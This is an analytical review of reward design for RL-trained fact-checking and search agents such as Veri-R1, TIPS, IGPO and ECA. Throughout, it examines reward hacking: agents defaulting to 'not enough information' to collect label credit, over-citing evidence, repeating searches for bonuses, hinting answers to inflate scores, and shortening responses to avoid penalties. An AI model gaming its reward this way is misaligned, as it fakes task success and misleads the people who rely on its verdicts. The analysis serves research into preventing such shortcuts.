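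Aly, Guo and colleagues accepted this trade-off in a later competition on FEVEROUS, described in *Fact Extraction and VERification Over Unstructured and Structured information (FEVEROUS) Shared Task* (2021). They allowed each system up to five sentences and 25 table cells of evidence and discarded any excess without penalty. The winning system's precision was 8%. They preferred a limit to a precision score because annotators miss valid evidence, and a precision score would penalise systems for finding it.

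Veri-R1 has no separate limit on citations and relies on intersection over union, which has the weakness that Aly and colleagues wanted to avoid. A reward could combine intersection over union with a citation limit. If the limit were five, an agent unsure which passages were gold could no longer cite all nine, and it would still lose some reward for each irrelevant passage it cited.

### Choosing NEI when evidence is short

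The exemption for NEI gives an agent a reason to answer NEI when it expects to cite half of the gold evidence or less. If the claim is really SUPPORT or REFUTE, w will be zero, so the agent gets no label credit for any answer. If the claim is really NEI, answering NEI earns the full 2. The evidence and format rewards do not depend on the label the agent gives. Answering NEI therefore never earns less than answering SUPPORT or REFUTE, and it earns more on average if there is any chance that NEI is correct.

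The simple model of three-part claims from the previous section shows where the agent's choice changes. In this case, the agent has confirmed some parts of a claim, found no problem, and cites one gold passage for each confirmed part. The table gives the average label credit for its two main options, out of a maximum of 2.

| Parts confirmed | Answer SUPPORT, without w | Answer SUPPORT, with w | Answer NEI |
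|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After confirming one of the three parts, the agent should answer SUPPORT if the reward has no validity weight and NEI if it does. After confirming two, SUPPORT is the better answer even with the weight, because of half credit. Without half credit, NEI would be the better answer until the agent had confirmed all three.

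This caution is appropriate in some ways. Veri-R1's prompt says to answer NEI when the available evidence is insufficient to decide the claim, and an agent that has found one passage out of three doesn't yet have enough. The agent also has no incentive to stop early, because the reward doesn't penalize searches and is much higher for confirming all three parts than for answering NEI.

But the true labels use a different definition of NEI. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose it when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. If the true label is SUPPORT, an agent that answers NEI because it found too little evidence has followed the prompt but gets no label credit, the same as an agent that guesses REFUTE. The weight keeps unsupported guesses from earning a reward, but it rewards caution only when the true label is NEI.

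The boundary between NEI (not enough information) and REFUTE also varies between datasets. Annotators for FEVER were told to label the claim that Shakira is Canadian NEI when the evidence is a sentence describing her as Colombian, because people can have two nationalities. Annotators for FEVEROUS were told to label it REFUTE, because a reader would feel misled by the claim. An agent that learned from FEVER's labels to answer NEI on such claims would lose reward for that answer under FEVEROUS's labels.

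The incentive becomes a shortcut if the agent learns to answer NEI because its searches usually fail. Early in training, an agent may rarely cite more than half of the gold evidence. When it doesn't, the label makes no difference to the reward on SUPPORT and REFUTE claims, while answering NEI on NEI claims gives a reward of 2, so training pushes the choice of label only towards NEI. The evidence reward counteracts this by making successful searches more likely. Once the agent regularly finds complete evidence, answering SUPPORT or REFUTE correctly also increases its reward. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well the agent searches when training starts.

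An agent that answers NEI without searching can still earn full label credit whenever NEI is correct. The 2018 competition had the same loophole, and one entry's results look very much like an example of it. That team, which later withdrew, found complete evidence for 0.01% of the claims that needed it and had a label accuracy of 33.45%. Its FEVER score was 30.20%, above the organisers' baseline of 27.45% but slightly below what always answering NEI would have scored. Nearly all of the team's score must have come from NEI claims.

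FEVEROUS offers a way to close the loophole. Its annotators also recorded the most relevant evidence they could find for NEI claims, and systems had to return this evidence to get credit for an NEI verdict. Veri-R1 could have done the same for its FEVEROUS claims. However, Veri-R1 notes in its discussion of how it evaluates NEI claims that such annotations can be subjective. A strict weight could therefore penalize an agent for choosing different but equally relevant passages.

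The results of the FEVEROUS competition suggest that the stricter rule has its own risks. The two best systems never answered NEI. Aly and colleagues attribute the poor results on NEI partly to the evidence requirement and partly to the shortage of NEI examples, which made up only about 3% of the training claims. One of the two teams also tried creating extra NEI examples from claims with incomplete evidence, but the resulting model answered NEI too often. It had trouble distinguishing incomplete evidence from complete evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. A Veri-R1 agent has to make the same distinction when it decides whether to answer NEI.

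It isn't clear how the validity weight changed the agent's behaviour in Veri-R1. After training, the Qwen model's accuracy on NEI claims in EX-FEVER rose from 42% to 67%, while the Llama model's accuracy on NEI claims in FEVEROUS fell from 36% to 32%. Higher accuracy on NEI claims could come from better judgement or from answering NEI more often. To tell which, we would need to know how often the agent answered NEI on SUPPORT and REFUTE claims, with and without the weight, and whether it had searched properly first.

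## What did training with and without these terms show?

He et al. trained Veri-R1 with the full reward, then repeated the training without the evidence reward and without the validity weight. The agents improved a great deal with the full reward, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the two evidence terms.

### The models, the claims and the scores

He and colleagues used GRPO to train two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters. They drew about 3,000 training claims per label from each of FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, then applied their GPT-4o filter.

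They tested the agents on other claims from the same two datasets and on three datasets not used in training: FEVER, SciFact (claims about scientific findings, checked against research papers) and HOVER (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles). Each test set had the same number of claims for each label. HOVER has only two labels, SUPPORTED and NOT SUPPORTED.

There are three accuracy scores, each stricter than the one before:

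- **Label accuracy** is the share of claims with the right label.
- **Verification accuracy** also requires the agent to cite all the gold evidence, but allows extra citations.
- **Joint accuracy** requires the right label and exactly the gold evidence.

On the Varn Bridge claim, a SUPPORT answer that cites only a and b counts only towards label accuracy. If it cites a, b, c and an irrelevant passage, it also counts towards verification accuracy. It has to cite exactly a, b and c to count towards joint accuracy. For an NEI claim, an answer with the right label counts towards all three scores.

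### Results with the full reward

The table gives joint accuracy in percent. "Fine-tuned" models learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had written. "Offline" models trained with the same reward as Veri-R1, but during training they received the evidence in the prompt, mixed with other sentences, instead of searching for it. "Online" models are the Veri-R1 agents. All the models had to search during the test.

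| Model | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact | HOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 16.89 | 17.62 | 19.00 | 22.78 | 46.30 |
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | 16.33 | 17.62 | 19.89 | 23.77 | 44.30 |
| Qwen 3B, offline | 19.16 | 18.00 | 30.11 | 28.41 | 45.80 |
| Qwen 3B, online | 28.91 | 31.69 | 49.11 | 38.82 | 53.70 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 14.17 | 14.96 | 26.00 | 24.33 | 53.60 |
| Llama 3B, untrained | 13.27 | 17.24 | 13.11 | 14.35 | 31.70 |
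| Llama 3B, online | 19.27 | 28.52 | 40.11 | 31.65 | 52.60 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 26.64 | 24.71 | 41.11 | 38.26 | 59.30 |

Online training produced the best 3-billion-parameter model of each family on every dataset. Fine-tuning had almost no effect. He and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models copied the format of GPT-4o's reasoning without learning to verify.

Comparing the offline and online models shows how much it helped to practise searching. One published case tested the claim that successful Olympic competitors receive medals and that first place earns a medal for the highest achievement in a non-military field. The offline model repeated one general query about the criteria for Olympic medals and answered NEI. The online model split the claim in two, searched for each part and correctly answered SUPPORT. Both had trained on the same reward, so the difference between them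 doesn't show the effect of the evidence terms. The natural comparison would be an agent that learned to search with a label-only reward, but the table doesn't include one.

### Better citing or better judgement

Joint accuracy can rise a lot with little change in the verdicts. On FEVER, Qwen's joint accuracy rose by 30.1 points, but its verification accuracy rose by only 8.7 and its label accuracy by 6.8. The other 21.4 points of the joint gain came from answers that already had the right label and all the gold evidence, and no longer included extra citations. Removing those citations helps readers check the sources faster, but it doesn't make more verdicts correct.

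All three scores rose by about 12 points on FEVEROUS, but on EX-FEVER label accuracy rose by 18.4 points, more than joint accuracy did.

The difference between joint and verification accuracy also explains how a 3-billion-parameter agent could beat GPT-4o. The trained Qwen model had higher joint accuracy on every dataset except HOVER. GPT-4o scored higher on verification accuracy, which does not penalize extra citations, on every dataset except EX-FEVER.

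Other fact-checking systems show a similar gap. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) compares two sources of evidence for FEVEROUS claims. Switching to the better source raised the score for correct answers with complete evidence from 32.41 to 42.02, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.09% to 70.05%. Changing only the submitted evidence raised the score by 7.92 points, most of the total gain.

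### Training without the evidence reward

He et al. ran this test only on Qwen and tracked the evidence score (intersection over union). The score kept rising during training with the evidence reward, but without the reward it rose for about 40 steps and then fell.

An agent is expected to do better on a score when it is rewarded for it. The later fall is more informative because it suggests that the rest of the reward was not enough to keep the agent citing well.

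The evidence score alone can't show whether the agent was missing gold passages or adding irrelevant ones. If the validity weight stayed in place, as seems likely, over-citing is a plausible cause, because the agent would still need the gold evidence to earn its label reward, but irrelevant citations wouldn't reduce its reward. Plotting the hit rate for the same run would settle the question.

### Training without the validity weight

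To test the weight, He and colleagues trained both models with and without it, keeping the evidence reward in place. They tracked verification accuracy and the evidence cover rate, their term for the share of responses that cite all the gold evidence.

Throughout training, both models had higher verification accuracy with the weight than without it. Without it, Qwen's cover rate dropped sharply after about 60 steps. He et al. conclude that the agent had found a shortcut and that the weight prevents this kind of reward hacking.

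The paper describes no sudden fall in coverage for Llama. It reports that a model trained without the weight gradually got better at finding gold evidence but stayed below the version trained with it. It is unclear whether this model was Llama or Qwen after its coverage fell. Both models had lower verification accuracy, but the paper reports the sudden fall in coverage, which is the main evidence of hacking, only for Qwen.

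Either a shortcut or unstable training could explain the drop. The shortcut explanation is consistent with the reward, because without the weight a partial check reduces the agent's reward very little. A shortcut should have lowered coverage but not label accuracy, while instability should have lowered both. The ablation plots show verification accuracy and coverage but not label accuracy, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

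Verification accuracy and the cover rate both ignore extra citations, although the weight gives an agent more reason to over-cite. An agent that responded by citing everything it retrieved would score better on both. The finished models don't seem to have done this. For Qwen, the gap between verification and joint accuracy shrank on four of the five test sets and hardly changed on FEVEROUS.

The test scores also allow a more direct check on what the weight is for. If it worked as intended, more of the agent's correct SUPPORT and REFUTE verdicts should come with complete evidence. The published scores are enough to calculate that share before and after training with the full reward:

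| Dataset | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 30% | 46% | 25% | 37% |
| EX-FEVER | 21% | 26% | 26% | 31% |
| FEVER | 66% | 73% | 63% | 73% |
| SciFact | 48% | 39% | 32% | 47% |

The share rose in seven of the eight cases, but often not by much. On EX-FEVER, about seven in ten correct verdicts still lacked some of the gold evidence after training, for both models. Annotators miss valid evidence, so some of these agents may have cited other passages that were just as good. Even so, agents trained with the weight clearly still gave right answers with incomplete evidence. Without the same figures for an agent trained without the weight, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase the weight caused.

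### How much of the gain came from NEI claims

Always answering NEI would give a joint accuracy of 33.3% on each of the four datasets with three labels. That is higher than the trained Qwen agent's joint accuracy on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, and higher than GPT-4o's.

On EX-FEVER, Qwen gained 11.0 points on SUPPORT claims, 6.1 on REFUTE and 25.1 on NEI. Each label makes up a third of the test set, so the overall gain is the average of the three, 14.1 points, and NEI claims account for 59% of it.

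| Dataset | SUPPORT gain | REFUTE gain | NEI gain | Overall gain | NEI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40.7 | 45.0 | 4.7 | 30.1 | 5% |
| FEVEROUS | 20.1 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 13% |
| SciFact | 9.3 | 12.2 | 26.6 | 16.0 | 55% |
| EX-FEVER | 11.0 | 6.1 | 25.1 | 14.1 | 59% |

Almost none of the large gain on FEVER therefore came from NEI claims. If Qwen's accuracy on NEI claims had not changed, its joint accuracy on EX-FEVER would have risen from 17.6% to 23.3% instead of 31.7%. NEI claims also accounted for 62% of Llama's gain on SciFact, but only 28% on EX-FEVER and 3% on FEVER. On FEVEROUS, Llama got worse on NEI claims.

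HOVER has no separate NEI label, but its NOT SUPPORTED claims also appear to need no evidence, because each model's score on them is the same for all three measures. Qwen's gain on HOVER came entirely from SUPPORTED claims.

A large NEI share could reflect the exemption in the validity weight or better judgement about missing evidence. What happened to the other labels gives some indication of which it was. (The published table of label accuracy by class has its FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER columns swapped for these models. The figures here follow the order that matches the overall scores.)

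Qwen's label accuracy on EX-FEVER rose from 51% to 53% on SUPPORT claims and from 35% to 64% on REFUTE claims. This suggests that Qwen didn't simply switch many of its answers to NEI, because that should have lowered its accuracy on both labels.

The gain on SciFact looks more suspicious. Label accuracy rose 9 points, nearly all of it from NEI claims, on which accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Accuracy on SUPPORT and REFUTE claims together stayed at 50%, and the share of them on which Qwen gave the right label and all the gold evidence fell from about 24% to 20%. The agent had trained on Wikipedia text, which is unlike SciFact's research papers, so its searches may have failed more often, and training had rewarded NEI most after a failed search. Still, Qwen could have learned to answer NEI in those cases because it is usually the honest answer.

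The offline models offer a rough control because they trained on the same reward but were given the evidence, so they had less reason to fall back on NEI. For both Qwen and Llama, offline training lowered accuracy on NEI claims in FEVEROUS, EX-FEVER and FEVER, and raised it only in SciFact. The online models did better than the offline ones on NEI in seven of eight comparisons. This is consistent with failed searches teaching an agent to fall back on NEI. It is equally consistent with online agents learning to recognise when evidence is missing, which offline agents had little chance to practise because they never had a search fail.

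Training can increase NEI answers even without a validity weight. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using only label, evidence and format terms in the reward and supplying the evidence in the prompt. On a set of real-world claims, the model's share of NEI answers rose from 16% to 26%, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The training data may explain part of the rise in NEI answers, because Su and colleagues had resampled it so that 30% of the claims were NEI.

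The breakdown shows that much of the improvement on two datasets needed no evidence, but it doesn't show that the exemption caused that improvement.

### Limits of the experiments

The ablation results are curves recorded during training, with no scores for the ablated agents on the five test sets. Outsiders can't easily run those tests themselves, because the Hugging Face page *Toward Autonomous and Faithful Claim Verification via Online Reinforcement Learning*, by the user H0key, offers the online and offline versions of both models for download but no model labelled as an ablation.

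The paper by He and colleagues reports no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so each curve may come from a single run. The abstract of their July 2026 conference version gives the same headline gains. A single run is weak evidence for a claim about rewards. In the experiments by Jayadas and colleagues, one version of the F1 reward beat the other by 0.9 points in two runs and lost by 1.0 in the third. The length of a run also mattered. In one of their runs, exact-match training had reached a score of 0.249 by step 180 and 0.318 by about step 310. In one of the pilot runs by Su and colleagues, a new reward term seemed to cut confident verdicts on weakly supported claims by more than 10 points. Over five runs, the average effect was a small increase in such verdicts, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

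Random variation of that size could not easily explain Qwen's 30-point gain on FEVER, but it could explain why one model's coverage dropped at step 60. The settings list three "agents", apparently the number of rollouts per claim. In a group that small, one unusual rollout can greatly change the advantages of the other two.

The EX-FEVER result needs extra caution because all the claims, for both training and testing, came from the dataset's development set. Even if no claim appears in both groups, the training and test claims are likely to share topics and articles, so the test is easier than one on unfamiliar material.

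The agents also searched a fixed local corpus, which He and colleagues name as a limitation. The web is much larger, changes constantly, and has no gold evidence labels. Searches would probably fail more often there, so the treatment of NEI would matter more.

Both trained models were small, and larger ones may respond differently to the NEI exemption. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 24% of FEVER's NEI claims right, compared with 50% for the 3-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues found that larger models tend to avoid the NEI label. Increasing the relative reward for NEI might help such a model, or the model might use the label too rarely for training to reinforce it.

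Finally, He and colleagues compared their chosen weight only with no weight at all. They did not try a different threshold, a weight that rises smoothly with the hit rate, or an all-or-nothing weight, which would have directly tested their argument for half credit.

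## Does paying for good retrieval help?

Veri-R1 scores the evidence that an agent cites in its final answer. A designer can also reward the agent whenever a search returns something useful. Whether this produces better answers depends a good deal on which rollouts get the reward and which words in those rollouts training reinforces.

### A bonus that only wrong answers can earn

The strongest negative result comes from the 2025 study by Jin and colleagues that also tested the format reward. To encourage good queries even when the agent failed to use what they returned, they added 0.1 to the reward of a correctly formatted rollout if it gave a wrong answer after retrieving a passage that contained the right one. A program searched the passages for the reference answer as a string.

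They trained Qwen2.5 base models (models without instruction tuning) with and without the bonus. The table gives average exact match on seven question-answering datasets.

| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons and barely changed in the fourth. The three smaller differences could be due to chance, because each score appears to come from a single training run. The largest drop, 0.049, is harder to attribute to chance because accuracy fell on all seven datasets. When Jin and colleagues varied the bonus for the 7-billion-parameter model, larger bonuses made accuracy worse.

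They suggest that the answer reward already encourages good queries, because an agent usually needs a good search to answer correctly. They also suspect that the string match pushes agents to search too narrowly. The perfume question shows how that could happen. A rollout that identifies Britney Spears and then runs out of searches has done half the work but gets no bonus, because none of its passages mentions McComb.

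These are the possible rewards in the 3-billion-parameter runs, for rollouts with correct formatting:

| Answer | Reference answer in the passages? | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right | No | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bonus rewards good retrieval only when the answer is wrong, so an agent that answers correctly from memory still gets 1. Veri-R1's validity weight instead lowers the reward for right labels without enough evidence and has no effect on wrong labels. The experiment therefore doesn't test the validity weight or any other condition on label credit.

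It is closer to a test of Veri-R1's evidence reward, which gives up to 1 even if the label is wrong. He and colleagues found that citations got worse without that reward. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result, because He and colleagues were measuring evidence and Jin and colleagues were measuring answers. The tasks also differ. Labels are much easier to guess than free-text answers, so a correct label is a weaker sign that the search worked, and a separate reward for evidence has more to add.

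The consolation credit may also have reinforced the wrong text. Suppose all five rollouts for a question fail, and only one of them retrieved the answer. That rollout gets a reward of 0.3, and the others get 0.2. Under GRPO, its advantage is +2 and theirs is −0.5. This difference comes entirely from the 0.1 bonus, and the advantage applies to every word in the rollout, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the good search.

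### Paying for every search

A cruder bonus rewards each search regardless of what it returns. If each search earns 0.1 and the agent is allowed three searches, it can add 0.3 to its reward by sending the same query three times and then guessing the answer.

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tested a bonus much like this as a baseline for their own method. It added 0.1 to the reward for every search that ran without an error. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average exact match fell from 37.3% to 29.5% with PPO but rose from 28.5% to 30.4% with GRPO. A second version added another 0.15 if the retrieved text contained the answer, whether or not the model's final answer was right. With this version, training of the larger model often collapsed, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 30.2% to 28.2% with PPO and from 30.9% to 26.4% with GRPO. The scores don't show whether pointless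 searching was the cause, but they suggest that Jin and colleagues' bonus had problems beyond its restriction to wrong answers.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, kept a bonus for searching but put two limits on it. They were training an agent for search engines that are sensitive to wording, where it may have to try many names and phrasings before the right page appears. Their bonus is

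search bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward

The answer reward is 0.9 times a grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which another language model assigns. Multiplying by the answer reward makes this a gated reward: a rollout with a grade of 0 gets no bonus, however much it searched. The bonus also stops growing after 30 calls. Before penalties for bad formatting and repetition, and before the limits on the total, the rewards are:

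| Grade | No calls | 10 calls | 30 calls or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

The bonus is too small to make a worse answer score higher than a better one. Nong and colleagues added the gate because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches or reward hacking.

However, the gate doesn't check whether the calls were useful. An agent that answers correctly from memory and makes 30 pointless calls earns the full bonus, and calls that run Python code count towards it just as searches do. Normalisation makes this worse. Suppose all 16 rollouts for an easy question are fully correct, and half of them make 10 calls while the other half make 30. The rewards differ by only 0.09, but normalisation turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. Wrong and right answers get the same two values in a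 group that is half right and half wrong. So on easy questions, the bonus can teach an agent to search more as strongly as the answer reward teaches it to be right on harder ones.

Training raised the 9-billion-parameter agent's scores on all three test sets, from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. We don't know how much the bonus contributed, because the ablations changed only how much text the agent could keep in its context. In one ablation, Nong and colleagues removed the mechanism that clears old search results from the context, and average tool calls dropped from 54.9 to 29.5. The bonus can't explain that drop, because both agents trained with the same bonus.

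A designer can also cap the total reward for retrieval. *STAMP* (2026) gives credit for a piece of evidence only to the search that first exposed it, and only if the rollout later verified it. The maximum reward depends on how much evidence the question requires, so extra searches can't increase it.

### Payments that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, which pays for progress without changing which policy is best, comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The payment for each step is

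F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the agent's situation before the step and s′ is its situation after. The potential, Φ, is a number the designer gives each situation to express how promising it is. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Most of the search-agent methods below set it to 1, so the added reward equals the change in potential.

In the perfume question from earlier, the agent starts at a potential of −8 (all potentials here are invented). Its first search finds Britney Spears, its second finds McComb, and its third adds nothing. The potential is 0 by definition once the agent has answered.

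| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | −8 | −5 | +3 |
| Search 2 | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Search 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Answer | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The payments add up to 8. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + (0 − Φ₃) = −Φ₀

Only the starting potential is left, and it is the same for every rollout on that question. An agent that searches three times and finds nothing gets extra rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8. An agent that guesses immediately gets a single extra reward of 8. Since every rollout gets the same extra 8 in total, the best policy under the answer reward is still the best.

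Because of this guarantee, retrieval rewards can't make an agent prefer evidence to memory, since a right answer earns the same total reward either way. They also have no effect on GRPO in its basic form, which uses only each rollout's total reward, because adding 8 to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages.

Rewarding good retrieval can help an algorithm that uses the reward at each step, such as PPO. Xie and colleagues note that even then, the true advantages don't change. The gain must come from making the reward easier for PPO's imperfect reward predictor to predict.

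Several common modifications break the guarantee:

- **Leaving out the final payment.** In the example, the agent that finds everything then gets 7 and the agent that finds nothing gets 0. This is an ordinary bonus for evidence, and it can change which policy is best. A designer may want that, but it is no longer potential-based shaping.
- **Clipping large payments.** Suppose the potential goes from −4 to −8, then to −6 and back to −4. The changes are −4, +2 and +2, which sum to 0. If the designer caps each change at 2 in either direction, they become −2, +2 and +2. The agent earns 2 for ending up where it started.
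- **Normalising payments within a group.** Subtracting the group's average payment turns the average into a price for each search. If the average is +1, a search that finds nothing costs the agent 1. If most of the group's searches were misleading and the average is −0.5, a search that finds nothing earns 0.5, and the agent can gain by making more of them.

### Paying for a more likely answer

To use any of this, a designer needs a potential, and one option requires no gold passages. During training, the software already has the reference answer, so it can calculate how likely a language model would be to write that answer given what the agent has found so far. A search earns credit if it raises this likelihood. The credit is based on the likelihood's logarithm, so going from 1% to 10% earns as much credit as going from 10% to 100%.

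#### TIPS

In TIPS, the scoring model is a frozen copy of the agent, replaced with a newer copy every few hundred steps. It reads the whole transcript up to the end of each search. Xie and colleagues scale the rewards to average about 0.2 per search, compared with 1 for a right answer, and set the final potential to zero, as the guarantee requires.

Compared with PPO on the answer reward alone, average exact match rose from 30.2% to 33.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 37.3% to 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of the improvement seems to come from more stable training. On the larger model, plain PPO gradually got worse partway through training, and GRPO collapsed after about 320 steps and never recovered.

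The results depended heavily on the scoring model. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with Llama 3.1 8B, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 29.0%, well below plain PPO. Larger shaping rewards also hurt one of the three models they tested. In theory, potential-based shaping leaves the best possible policy unchanged whatever the scoring model or reward scale, but a 500-step training run may end up far from that policy.

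A variation called history-max scored 35.2%, also below plain PPO. Xie and colleagues think it did badly because it discarded informative negative changes. Discarding them also breaks the telescoping sum, since an agent could be rewarded repeatedly for regaining the same progress.

#### IGPO

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, combined the same kind of search reward with GRPO. In their method, IGPO, the agent being trained does the scoring. IGPO normalises the search rewards and the answer rewards separately within each group, then credits each search with its own reward plus all later rewards. No final term cancels the total of the search rewards, so IGPO rewards a rollout for ending with better evidence.

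The ablation compares the two parts of the reward. The scores are average F1 on seven datasets, using Google search.

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Search payments only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The search rewards work surprisingly well on their own. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can't hack IGPO's search rewards, because an exploitable reward would usually have made training collapse. The result does rule out a catastrophic exploit, but a milder one could still exist, because the scoring model reads the agent's reasoning as well as the passages. An agent could raise the likelihood that model assigns to an answer by mentioning the answer before finding any evidence for it.

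They also tested for unfaithful reasoning. They took questions that both the IGPO agent and the ordinary GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out each answer from the rest of the transcript. Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO transcripts and 89.0% of the GRPO transcripts from the 7-billion-parameter model. The IGPO transcripts therefore contained more information about the answer, but the test doesn't show where that information came from. An agent that named its guess early would also do well.

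Wang and colleagues directly observed one problem that IGPO caused. A training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, which is the title of several books. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote one of them, but the reference answer was a different author, so the search received a reward of −0.81. An answer reward would also have marked the final answer wrong, but IGPO additionally penalises the search that found it.

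#### ECA

*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECA, a method designed to keep the agent's own words out of the score calculation. The scoring model receives only the question and the passages retrieved so far, so rephrasing a thought or hinting at an answer can't change the score unless it leads to different passages.

The better of ECA's two versions works like this for a group of eight rollouts with up to three searches each:

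1. After each search, a frozen copy of the agent scores the reference answer's likelihood.
2. Each search gets the final score minus the score just before that search, divided by 6. A search that finds only a linking fact, such as the singer's name, therefore shares the credit for what it makes possible later.
3. The software splits the eight rollouts into two random sets of four and compares each rollout with the average and spread of the other set. The result can't go above 2 or below −2.
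4. A search that returns no new passages can't get positive credit, so a repeated query can't profit from a good search after it.
5. The software multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage of the words in that search, including the reasoning just before the query. The final answer gets no evidence credit.

The split in the third step keeps each rollout out of the group it is compared with. Suppose one rollout out of eight finds a helpful passage and the rest find nothing. If the software compared it with all eight, a bigger gain would also increase the group's spread, and once the spread passed a minimum that ECA sets, the size of the gain would no longer affect its score. Below that minimum, the split makes only a small difference in this example. A gain of 1 in log-likelihood scores 0.67 with the split and 0.58 without it.

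The other version of ECA clips each search's gain at 2 before adding the gains up. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rollout whose three searches change the score by +4, −3 and 0. The real gain is 1, but after clipping it is 0, and the first search loses its credit. They state that neither version of ECA is potential-based shaping, because of the normalisation, the clipping and the restriction to search text.

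With ECA instead of GRPO, average exact match on seven datasets rose by 1.03 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 37.19% to 38.22%, and by 4.80 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 37.82% to 42.62%. The smaller model's gain is uncertain because it is about the size of the differences that Jayadas and colleagues saw between repeated runs, and average F1 fell slightly, from 45.87 to 45.80. On the larger model, RLOO, another algorithm that learns only from final answers, reached 40.56%, which is 2.06 points below ECA. More than half of the 4.80-point gain could therefore come from GRPO having done poorly in this setup.

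The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the credit had an effect. Every trained agent learned to use all three searches, but the small model trained on answers alone often wasted them by repeating queries. The share of its rollouts with a repeated query rose from 24% before training to 42% with GRPO, but was 25% with ECA. In one example, the question asked for the location of the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The GRPO agent sent the same query three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The ECA agent found the name, searched for Cabo Verde's location and answered "central Atlantic Ocean". The larger model repeated queries in 0.7% of rollouts with GRPO and 8.4% with ECA, so fewer repeated queries can't explain its improvement.

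The details of the method seem to matter as much as the idea. Wang and colleagues tried three changes to the clipped version on the small model, where it had scored 38.05% against 37.19% for plain GRPO:

| Change | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Credit only the query, not the reasoning before it | 35.27% |
| Spread the first search's credit over the whole rollout | 36.42% |
| Compare each rollout with all eight | 36.01% |

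All three did worse than no retrieval credit. The result for spreading the credit fits the suspicion that Jin and colleagues' bonus reinforced the wrong answer along with the search that preceded it. The result for crediting only the query is more doubtful. *IG-Search* (2026) also rewards information gain by crediting the words of the query, yet its 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.0%, 0.9 points more than the best earlier step-by-step method it was compared with.

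### Asking another model for the credit

The likelihood of the reference answer can be a poor measure of progress, because a passage may supply a necessary link without making that answer more likely. Some designers use a separate model to judge progress, or compare the searches with annotations. *StepSearch* (2025), for example, scores each search for new information, subtracts a penalty for redundancy, and rewards queries that share words with reference keywords.

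In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a rollout would end in a correct answer. They used about 60,000 rollouts on MuSiQue, a set of questions that link several facts, with labels for the "pivot" steps that produced a necessary sub-question or sub-answer. The potential is the logarithm of the predicted chance of success, so a step that raises the chance from 20% to 40% gets the same reward as one that raises it from 40% to 80%. At the end of the rollout, the predicted chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In principle, the total of these rewards then depends only on the question and the outcome.

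To discourage agents from taking extra steps just to collect more of these retrieval rewards, Liu and colleagues added a penalty that grows from the third step onwards. The penalty changes which policy is best, and it can itself be exploited. An agent trained with the answer reward and the penalty, but without PiCA's retrieval rewards, learned faster at first. It then made its responses shorter and shorter to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after about 100 training steps. With the retrieval rewards included, response length stayed stable.

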